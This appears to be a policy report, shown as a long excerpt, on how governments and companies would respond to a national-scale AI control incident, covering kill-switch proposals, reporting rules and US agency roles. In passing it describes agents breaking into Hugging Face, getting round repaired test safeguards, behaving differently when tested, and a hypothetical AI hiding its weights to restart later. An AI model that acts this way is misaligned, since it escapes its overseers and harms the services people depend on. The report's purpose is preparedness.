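Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His assessment is preliminary, and he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing up networks. His pessimism therefore does not apply to an incident in which one developer or a few cloud companies run every copy of the AI. All known control incidents so far have been of this smaller kind.

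### Proposals for a mandatory off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Possible triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

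Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, it must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and could be fined $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would give operators of the smallest covered systems a strong incentive to comply and operators of the largest a weaker one.

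California's November report recommends a similar power for state officials. They could use it when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent.

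Neither proposal is law. The House bill was still in committee in late November, and California's legislature would have to approve the recommendations.

One argument for a mandatory off switch is that a developer might wait too long to suspend a popular model, because doing so costs it money and may amount to an admission of fault. California's power would apply when a company refused to act, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), or when it was unable to, according to Al Bayan.

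Planning how to shut down a model would be useful even if no official ever ordered it, because a company may discover during an emergency that it can't find every copy of its own model. California's report proposes that developers agree in advance with cloud companies on procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

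One objection is that lawmakers have not settled who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified, which Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider "dangerously unclear" in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* An official who does not know which hospitals depend on a model could do great harm by suspending it. An official might also abuse the power against a disfavoured company, and an attacker who forged an order or hijacked the mechanism could cause a national outage. California's requirement for the least restrictive measure and the possibility of court review address some of these concerns, but courts may take days to decide.

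The House bill also has large gaps. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents inside structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill may also miss open-weight models, because a model that people download free and run themselves may have no operator with $500 million in revenue. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes a separate debate over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with American ones.

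Requiring developers to build and test an off switch seems easier to justify than giving the government the power to use it. Building and testing the switch takes developers some work, while the government's power is useful mainly in the rare case where a developer refuses to act and the government has better information or judgement. A 15-day reporting deadline would make that case even rarer, because an incident could be over before DHS heard about it.

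### Restoring services when the model is at fault

Restoring from clean backups, the usual way to recover from a cyberattack, can also work when someone has tampered with an AI system, provided the backup is older than the tampering. It does not help if the fault is in the model's own behaviour, because the backup contains the same fault.

Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, presented an analysis of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. Those incidents came from public reports and predate today's agents, so the share may be different now. According to the NIST (2026) workshop programme, Robert Saul, who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase of the usual response needs rethinking when the affected asset is a model or an agent.

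If a new version caused the incident, the developer can return to the previous one. If an agent misused access it should not have had, its operator can give it a narrower task and fewer permissions. If the model behaves badly in situations that nobody can reliably avoid, the developer may have to retrain it, which could take far longer than restoring a server. Meanwhile, operators would need a fallback or another model, which may have the same weakness.

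Responders also have to correct what the system did before they stopped it. A bank could replace a faulty model in an hour and still have thousands of wrong payments to trace. Restoring a database from a backup would remove an agent's false entries, but also any correct ones that staff had made since the backup.

Investigators also need evidence from the faulty system. The October practices recommend keeping the model's weights and the environment it ran in, as far as the investigation requires. Someone therefore has to store a possibly dangerous model safely while others try to get rid of it.

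### What would justify a restart

According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for operators to confirm that monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing connections and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart agents. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the level of risk. These checks are necessary, but most of them concern the safeguards around the agent rather than its behaviour. When OpenAI repaired its test environment and resumed testing in July 2026, agents got around the repairs by the next day.

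A stronger case for restarting would include evidence about the cause:

- Investigators can explain what went wrong and, ideally, make it happen again in a closed test.
- After the repair, the same situation and variations on it no longer produce the failure.
- The system behaves well with real work when it can only give advice, or when a person approves each action.
- Operators have practised shutting it down again and can return to their fallback.

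Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. Operators could then restore the service to a few customers before everyone else. Starting with a few customers also helps with a problem Somani and colleagues raise, that models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

Passing many tests doesn't rule out frequent failures in use. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, hospitals that sent the system 100,000 requests a day might see 100 failures a day, even if the tests closely resembled real use.

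How much evidence to require before restarting the system depends on what people lose while it is off. A company that uses a model to draft emails can wait for a full explanation. A hospital with a poor fallback may reasonably restart sooner, with a person checking each decision, because the delay already puts its patients at risk.

### Knowing when the incident is over

Harm can stop long before anyone knows its cause, as it did after the halt to American flights in November 2026. A government should therefore be able to end its emergency measures while the investigation continues, and say clearly that it has not yet found the cause.

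The end of an incident is easiest to recognise when the cause was a faulty update. The developer withdraws the update, the errors stop and operators repair the damage. When AI agents are involved, a quiet period is weaker evidence that the incident is over, because the agents may have lost access only temporarily or left something behind. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI system that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a program that restarts it when the news suggests that restrictions are ending. No known agent has done this, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such a system might be extremely slow.

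Gruetzemacher argues that responders must remove the threat before they lift containment, or they may return to the situation they started with. His surest method is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected infrastructure, but he doubts governments would do either after anything less than a near-existential disaster.

For less extreme incidents, officials could agree in advance on the conditions for declaring the incident over. Developers and operators would have to account for every copy of the agent and replace every password it might have read. Services would have to run normally without emergency measures, and monitoring would have to find no new activity for a fixed period. Decoys, which the October practices recommend, could help by revealing an agent where it should not be. Nobody can account for every copy of an open-weight model, so after an incident involving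 one, officials could say only that the harm had stopped and that operators had fixed the weaknesses they knew about.

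## Coordination between AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments

Several organisations must work together to account for every copy of an agent and every password it read, and to complete almost every earlier step of the response. A power company can switch to manual operation on its own, but it needs the developer or host to suspend the model behind its software, and the cloud company to identify who rents a suspicious machine. The developer, host and cloud company, in turn, cannot tell which towns have lost water.

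### Who knows what and who can act

The entries in this table are what one would usually expect. Contracts and national laws can change them a good deal.

| Party | What it probably knows | What it can do | Is it a likely victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests to its hosted models, recent updates, earlier test results | Suspend a customer or a model it hosts | Usually not |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which machines, and their traffic | Switch the machines off | Usually not |
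| Organisation using the model | The agent's instructions, permissions and records | Revoke the agent's accounts | Sometimes |
| Infrastructure operator | What failed, where and when | Isolate its systems and use a fallback | Yes |
| Sector regulator | Reports from one sector | Give orders to that sector, but seldom to an AI developer | No |
| Cyber agency | Technical traces from several victims, secret intelligence | Warn, advise and send help | Usually not |
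| Local government | Which residents lack water, heating or an ambulance | Run shelters and local emergency services | Yes, with its residents |
| Foreign government | Similar failures at home, perhaps the source | Give orders to companies on its territory | Possibly |

The developer may have the best evidence and the fastest way to stop the incident while its own business runs normally. It has no public authority to decide whether a hospital should lose access to its model. A government may have that authority but at first knows little beyond what others choose to tell it. The hospital bears the harm and may have neither the evidence nor any control over the model.

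The Future Society based its account of these gaps on a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, who did not agree on everything. Developers understand how a model behaves, but only the companies that deploy it see some of its effects. Confidentiality clauses typically stop each side from seeing the other's data. Nobody can then tell whether a fault came from the original model, later training, the software around it or the way a customer uses it, so each company can plausibly blame another.

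### Why companies disclose late

A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press. The experts in London saw no single remedy, because punishment discourages disclosure, a purely mandatory system can produce thin reports that companies write only to comply, and a voluntary one misses serious harm.

Ordinary legal advice shows some of this caution. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, a guide for American companies, recommends involving lawyers early so that the assessment of an event is part of a "privileged internal investigation". Privilege generally lets a company keep such material from its opponents in court. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) suggests that outside lawyers direct practice exercises for the same reason. Both guides also tell companies to prepare for prompt reporting,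 so they are not advising concealment. But involving lawyers early may mean that an engineer has to wait for one before calling a hospital about a suspected fault.

Liability law does little to speed up coordination. In most countries a victim has to prove that a particular company was careless, which is very hard if the harm came from several decisions that were each reasonable. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made this easier by presuming causation, then withdrew it in early 2025. The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability for some serious incidents, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability might make companies more careful before an incident, but it would give them even more reason to dispute afterwards that their model was involved.

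Separating the warning from the explanation would probably help more. A law could bar courts from treating an early warning as an admission of fault, and give the company longer to explain the cause. OpenAI spent weeks investigating before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. It could have sent a two-line message naming the affected website without doing most of that work.

### Operators who cannot tell which model they use

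An operator that gets its AI through a software vendor might never notice if the vendor switched to a cheaper model. If a developer then announces a fault in one version of its model, a water company that uses such a vendor doesn't know whether the warning applies to it. The developer may not know either, because its customer is the vendor.

Investigators often cannot establish which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it runs, according to The Future Society. Registers solve part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk systems before deployment, and US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their own AI systems. But these records mostly describe a system as its designers built it, while faults often come from how a customer has connected or altered it. They also tend to leave out models that developers use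 only internally, like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The Future Society wants a public register of AI systems in high-stakes fields, including a history of changes. For infrastructure, a confidential register seems safer, because a public list showing which model each waterworks uses would help attackers. An operator can get much of the benefit without a register by requiring its vendors to name the model and version they use and to announce changes. The operator could test this arrangement once a year by asking all its vendors whether they use a particular model and timing their answers.

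### Rivals with pieces of the same evidence

An attacker using a tool like ARTEX can spread an attack across models from several developers. Each developer might see only a few odd requests, which would look much more serious if viewed together. To combine them, the companies would have to share information about customers and security failures with their rivals.

Worries about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, make companies more reluctant to share safety information. The Future Society recommends that governments give legal protection to companies that share it, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also supports a trusted intermediary, similar to the centres through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The intermediary would collect sensitive reports and pass them on in anonymous or aggregated form.

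Anonymous reports are useful for learning from past incidents but of little use in an emergency. A hospital that hears only that an unnamed customer of an unnamed developer has a problem cannot tell which stolen password to cancel. The intermediary would also need a faster service that sends account names, addresses and times to a few named people at each company. Sharing traces of an attack should be fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, but a joint decision by rivals to suspend their models could look more like an agreement to restrict supply. The companies and their governments should settle before an incident whether such a decision would be legal.

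### Too few specialists

In a national incident, affected customers would have to queue for help from the people who understand the faulty system. Suppose a developer has 40 people who can investigate misbehaving agents, and each customer needs four of them for a week. The developer can then help ten customers a week. If 200 customers need help, the last ten wait 19 weeks before anyone starts on their case.

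These numbers are invented, and much of the work would not need repeating, because once specialists have found the fault at one company, they can publish instructions for the rest, as they did after the CrowdStrike update. This works less well if agents have done different things in each network. The developer may also help its largest customers first, although a small water company could be in much greater danger than a large retailer. An order of priority based on danger to life would be easier to agree on before an incident.

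Governments also have AI specialists, but many work in bodies that cannot give companies orders. The Future Society notes that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, mostly have no enforcement powers. They rely on companies to give them access to unreleased models voluntarily, and companies might stop if the institutes began to punish them. Regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise to use them on AI. Formal links between the institutes and regulators would help, although during an incident the developer, the cyber agency, the regulator and the minister could all call the same few specialists.

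### Reporting duties and deadlines

Five sets of rules cover much of what companies in the European Union and the United States have to report, or soon will.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national market authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
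| EU Code of Practice, most advanced general-purpose models | Developers that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
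| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | Companies in critical infrastructure, to CISA | 72 hours for a substantial incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a detailed rule from CISA. The agency missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027. Until then, federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, while CISA only encourages other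 organisations to do so.

Reporting deadlines are less strict than they look because they start when a company recognizes the incident, which can be well after it begins. Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved. If learning this took nine days, as in the attack on Hugging Face, a report on day 11 would still be on time. CIRCIA's 72 hours start when a company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, so an operator that mistakes a runaway agent for a software bug may not know it has anything to report.

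Some AI incidents could fall outside the rules altogether. According to National Law Review, CIRCIA covers only events that happen "without lawful authority", so a developer's own faulty update might not count. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident has the same gap. SB 53 mostly concerns deaths, injuries and "catastrophic risk", which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) puts at roughly dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A two-day failure of card payments might not qualify under SB 53 either.

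Several authorities can also each receive an accurate report of a different part of the same incident. If a shared model failed at a bank, a hospital and a power company, each might tell its own regulator about an isolated fault, while the developer reported to California or to nobody. One company can also owe several reports. According to Mondaq, defence contractors with security clearances must also notify the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell the financial regulator within four days of deciding that an incident meets the regulator's disclosure test.

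The government has tried to reduce the overlap. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rules to existing ones. A company will not have to report an incident to CISA if it has already reported it to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. On 9 November, CISA also released a more detailed voluntary form, with standard terms for attackers' methods, so that its staff can connect incidents that seem unrelated.

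The form includes questions about malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats. None of these quite describes an AI agent that broke its limits after an organisation authorised it. A question about which AI model and version the affected system used would be easy to add, though many operators could not answer it yet.

### Why a report is not yet a response

The agents that broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 had lost their access by 13 July. A report filed 72 hours after the break-in would have met CIRCIA's deadline but come too late to help Hugging Face, although it could still help the next victim.

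Agencies also need people to read the reports they receive. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq. If 1% of them reported the same incident, CISA would receive 3,160 reports. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 22 people three eight-hour days. Software could sort them faster, but a person would still have to identify the few reports that explained the rest. In Australia, even the single email about the Medicare breach took days to reach the right people.

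Whoever receives an incident report needs the knowledge to interpret it and the legal power to act on it. The Future Society concludes that regulators rarely have both, and that without enforcement, reporting duties only speed up the documentation of incidents. Many organisations have untested response plans and staff who learned the procedures too long ago to remember them. Aviation and nuclear safety rules require emergency exercises.

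The experts left open whether a report should automatically trigger consequences, such as a temporary limit on the model. An automatic rule would save time in an emergency but give companies another reason not to report. A reasonable compromise might be to base the consequences on how the company responds. If it has already suspended the agent and warned the victims, officials may need to do little more.

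In the first few hours, a short alert is more useful than a full report. It could name the model and version, describe what the system did, list the affected accounts and give the phone number of an available engineer. The full report can follow within 72 hours or 15 days.

### The channel between the United States and China

An incident can involve a model from one country, running on servers in another and doing damage in a third. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Players of *Robot Insurgency* at RAND had asked for a similar channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

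The US-China channel would matter most if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line.

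The US and Chinese governments could probably agree on what a catastrophe is. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a definition that is consistent with both California's law and the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. But if the governments warned each other only of catastrophes, a warning might come after dozens of people had died, when it would be less useful. If they reported every odd action by an AI agent, officials might stop reading the messages. As a middle course, each government could report any agent that it finds in the other country's critical infrastructure or knows has escaped from a company on its own territory.

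A government could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. The channel would still have some value, because the other side can check certain kinds of information itself. For example, a victim that receives a list of stolen passwords can look for their use and cancel them, even if it distrusts the sender.

It is unclear whether the channel works yet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that before travelling to China in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described a direct way for the two countries to alert each other as an aim of the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people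 involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. An unwritten understanding would not give duty officers a contact to call in an emergency.

### RAND's "Societal Warfare" games

Coordination can also fail within a country. Julia Arnold, Smith and colleagues ran seven two-hour games at RAND between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. As in "Robot Insurgency", they played the president's security advisers.

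In the scenario, China runs a propaganda campaign in the United States that exploits anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart.

The games also exposed gaps between federal and state government. State and local officials might face the campaign first and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or an understanding of the AI systems involved. Smith and colleagues recommend naming a clear lead for campaigns that cross state lines, forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and preparing to work with allies to identify attackers.

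A mayor might know within an hour that a data centre is on fire but not that hospitals in other states depend on it, while a federal agency might know about the hospitals but not the fire. However, the players were all acting as federal advisers, so the games are better evidence of what the federal government would lack than of what a mayor or governor would do. The scenario also involves human attackers who exploit fear of AI. An AI system that failed by itself would cause some of the same confusion, but probably not as much organised propaganda.

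### Telling the public

Officials gave differing accounts of the halt to American flights in November 2026, but this probably mattered little to passengers, who mainly needed to know whether their flight would leave. In a wider incident, people would need to know whether the water is safe, where they can pay with cash and how to reach an ambulance. Officials who disagree about the cause can still agree on those instructions, so it makes sense to publish them separately from any explanation.

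When a government explains what investigators have checked so far, it can add the time of the statement, what they don't yet know and when the next statement will come. A later correction then looks less like a contradiction. Some people may still not be persuaded. Players in Smith and colleagues' games found that hostile stories succeeded more because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies than because the stories were convincing. A familiar local doctor or the water company may be more persuasive than a minister.

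Forged messages make it harder for governments to inform the public during an AI incident. AI tools can imitate a person's voice, so someone could fake a recording of a minister telling people not to drink the water. If the real minister denied it, people would hear two conflicting messages that sound equally official. People need to know in advance which few channels the government will use, so they can compare the messages on them. These channels should include radio and printed notices, because the internet may be down.

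Operators face a more dangerous version of this, since a forged order could get them to shut down a working service. They should confirm such an order by calling the sender back on a number they had before the incident. Digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it, are faster but offer no protection if an attacker has stolen the sender's key. Calling back takes a few minutes, but that delay is usually minor compared with the harm of wrongly cutting off a hospital.

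### The companies' own crisis planning

AI companies are preparing too, partly for a public revolt. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an Axios article from 9 October, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working privately through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. This shows how worried they are, but it is weak evidence about the date because the article doesn't explain how they made the forecast.

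The planning Curi describes is mostly about the political aftermath. Companies expect the public to turn against them and assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down, so they are trying to educate members of Congress now and influence the laws Congress would consider after a disaster. This has some public benefit, since lawmakers who already understand open-weight models are less likely to order a shutdown that cannot work. But the companies also have an obvious interest in how strict those laws are.

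OpenAI told Axios that its teams run preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and that it does not regard these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The Axios article does not mention any exercises with hospitals, banks or power companies, though the AI companies may hold them privately.

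## What existing national plans cover

AI companies mostly keep their crisis planning private, while governments publish more of theirs. Five questions help to compare the government plans: what triggers the plan, who leads the response, what the leader can compel others to do, whether the plan covers an AI system that causes harm without an attacker, and whether anyone has practised it.

The United States, China, Britain, the European Union and Australia all have arrangements that would apply to part of a national-scale AI incident. Most of these started as plans for other emergencies, usually cyberattacks. There is little public evidence that anyone has practised them for an AI incident.

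### The American directive on cyber incidents

The American response to a large cyber incident is based on PPD-41, a directive the Obama administration issued in July 2016. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event "occurring on or conducted through a computer network" that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control.

This definition does not require malice. An AI agent that deletes a hospital's records without being told to meets it, and so does a faulty update that stops card payments. The pending CIRCIA reporting rule is narrower, so the government could respond fully to an event that no company had a duty to report. It is less clear whether the definition covers a medical model that gives bad advice while every computer works as designed. A lawyer could argue that bad advice damages the integrity of information, but that stretches the wording.

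For a significant incident, the directive divides the federal work among three leaders:

- **The FBI leads the threat response.** It investigates, collects evidence, works out who was responsible, links related incidents and looks for ways to disrupt the threat.
- **CISA leads the asset response** on behalf of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps victims protect and repair their systems, and works out who else is at risk, including from a cascade.
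- **The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.** It brings together what the agencies know about the threat and identifies what they don't know.

A private company that falls victim deals with its own customers, lawyers and lost business, and the government typically stays out of that.

The FBI has its role because significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a hostile state. When an AI agent has acted without instructions, there may be no state or criminal behind the incident, but much of the FBI's work would still be useful because somebody has to collect the agent's records and find the other victims. The directive doesn't name anyone to deal with the AI developer. CISA would presumably do it, since it is part of Homeland Security, which is responsible for the information technology sector.

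### The Cyber Unified Coordination Group

The agencies coordinate their work on a significant incident through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The senior committees of the National Security Council can set one up, as can the Cyber Response Group (a White House body that coordinates policy on such incidents) or any two of the agencies that usually attend it. A coordination group must also form if the incident affects an infrastructure operator whose failure the Secretary of Homeland Security judges could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

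Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the department responsible for each affected sector joins the group coordinating the response. If payments, hospitals and power failed together, the Treasury and the departments of health and energy would take part. The group would also combine with whoever was handling the physical effects, for example by running shelters and supplying emergency generators. On paper, this arrangement suits a national-scale incident quite well.

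However, the group has no power of its own. Its purpose is "unity of effort and not to alter agency authorities", and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. In an essay for CSIS, Faulhaber describes it as an informal forum and notes that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. He wants a lead organisation with more authority, and he wants a physical operations centre because a large attack might disrupt the networks officials would otherwise use to talk to each other.

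If an incident affects several government agencies, the agency that owns a system decides when to restart it. The budget office and the lead agencies can only give it a written recommendation. This is reasonable for an ordinary server, because its owner knows it best, but it is riskier for an AI agent with access to several agencies' networks, because one agency restarting it too early could expose the others.

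Under the directive, federal responders also generally defer to the affected company on warning other companies and the public. This protects victims from embarrassment and encourages them to ask for help. In a control incident, though, the company with the most information to disclose may be the developer whose agent caused the damage. Responders can still issue a statement if a significant federal interest requires it, after coordinating with the company as far as possible.

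Agencies have practiced these procedures. The annex required them to include the directive in their exercises within 180 days, and CISA runs a large exercise with industry, Cyber Storm, every two years. The government also formed a coordination group in December 2020 to respond to the newly discovered SolarWinds espionage campaign. Faulhaber still thinks the government needs to improve its handling of smaller attacks, particularly coordination and central leadership.

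### A national plan from 2016

PPD-41 ordered Homeland Security to write a detailed national plan, and the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* came out in 2016. The 2023 national cybersecurity strategy called for an update, which CISA (2023) scheduled for approval and publication by the end of 2024.

CISA published a draft update to the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which it labelled "pre-decisional" and said did not represent the government's final position. The comment period ended on 14 February 2025, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the 2016 plan presumably still applies.

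The plan is ten years old, but its age matters little for the FBI, CISA and the intelligence community, which would have the same basic roles in a new one. CISA said when it released the draft that it keeps the directive's lines of effort. The companies that matter have changed, however. In 2016 no hospital or bank depended on a general-purpose AI model, so planners had little reason to include steps for contacting a model's developer.

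In early 2026 the acting federal chief information security officer, Michael Duffy, brought together more than 60 cybersecurity leaders from civilian agencies to look for gaps and overlaps in how they would handle faster, larger attacks. He said afterwards that existing policies mostly came out of past incidents and do not account for the risks of AI, according to FedScoop's *White House looks to pilot AI, ‘empower CISOs’ in push to improve*. He also said that agencies could no longer respond to a massive incident by exchanging emails, phone calls and PDF files.

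### American plans for AI incidents

CISA ran the first federal exercise on a cyberattack involving a critical AI system in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also took part. CISA did not disclose the scenario. CISA official Clayton Romans said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to call during an AI incident. That result is modest but useful, given how long OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat in an Australian inbox. The participants Axios named were all technology companies, so the exercise probably did little to test how to keep a hospital or a power grid running.

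CISA planned to put the lessons into a playbook for AI security incidents. Nelson notes that the playbook shares NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, in which the AI system is the victim or target. An incident in which an agent broke its limits without an attacker would therefore seem to fall outside the playbook, though PPD-41 covers it.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. A passage reprinted by Raunak and Cihon calls for planning so that, "if systems fail, the impacts to critical services or infrastructure are minimized", and does not mention an adversary. The passage directs NIST to work with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks, but creates no new emergency power.

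The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are the main result so far. Executive Gov reports that NIST presented them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation. The practices fall under five headings (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and are the only American document here written mainly for AI systems that act without an attacker. Several of them go well beyond ordinary cybersecurity advice, according to National Law Review:

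- Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and should protect the monitoring software from the agents it watches.
- After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps with the investigation should come from a different family than the model under suspicion.
- Developers should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and check whether those took part.
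- Before restarting, developers should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did.
- If the incident happened during training, the repair should not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.
- Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including companies that were only a stepping stone, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

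If OpenAI had promptly followed the last of these practices in August, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach weeks sooner. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark anyway, because a court deciding whether a developer behaved reasonably will look for a written standard. That would give the practices some force, but only after the damage had been done.

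They are also written mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. A company that only uses agents can follow their advice too, but they contain little about, for example, how a hospital would treat patients while its agent is off. They also don't settle who in government takes charge. They recommend that developers meet their legal duties to report to CISA and the police, then voluntarily send details of what the agent did to one centre at NIST and another at the NSA. Neither centre has a lead role under PPD-41, so the officials who best understood the agent might not be running the response.

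The rest of American policy on advanced AI is voluntary as well. An executive order of 2 June 2026 ruled out compulsory licences for AI models and invited developers of the most capable ones to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and agencies find and fix software flaws. It does not require reporting, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The order and the clearinghouse may prevent some attacks, but neither sets out how to respond to one.

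### CISA's shrinking remit

CISA may be shifting its priorities away from incidents without an attacker. Its new strategy, *CISA 2030*, calls for "deprioritizing 'threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches'", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. An all-hazards approach prepares for the loss of a service whatever the cause, so it would cover a runaway agent or a faulty model that nobody had predicted.

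The phrase may matter less than it seems, because CISA also intends to focus on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, and protecting a power grid against hackers makes it more resistant to accidents too. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026) reports that the strategy includes work on superintelligence and better joint exercises. CISA has until about late April 2027 to explain how it will carry out the strategy.

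CISA's guidance for operators also depends little on what causes a disruption. In May 2026 it launched CI Fortify, which urges operators to practise running their machinery while cut off from suppliers, telephone networks and office systems, and to practise restoring damaged systems under the same conditions. Collins (2026), in *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, notes CISA's view that the same preparation helps with natural disasters and routine failures. A water company that can run for a week without outside connections can also run that long if it loses its AI supplier.

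A more immediate problem is that CISA may not be involved. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously*, reports that public discussion of the White House's AI task force has left CISA out. Experts told him that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA, which knows them. Under PPD-41, CISA would still lead assistance to victims.

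### China

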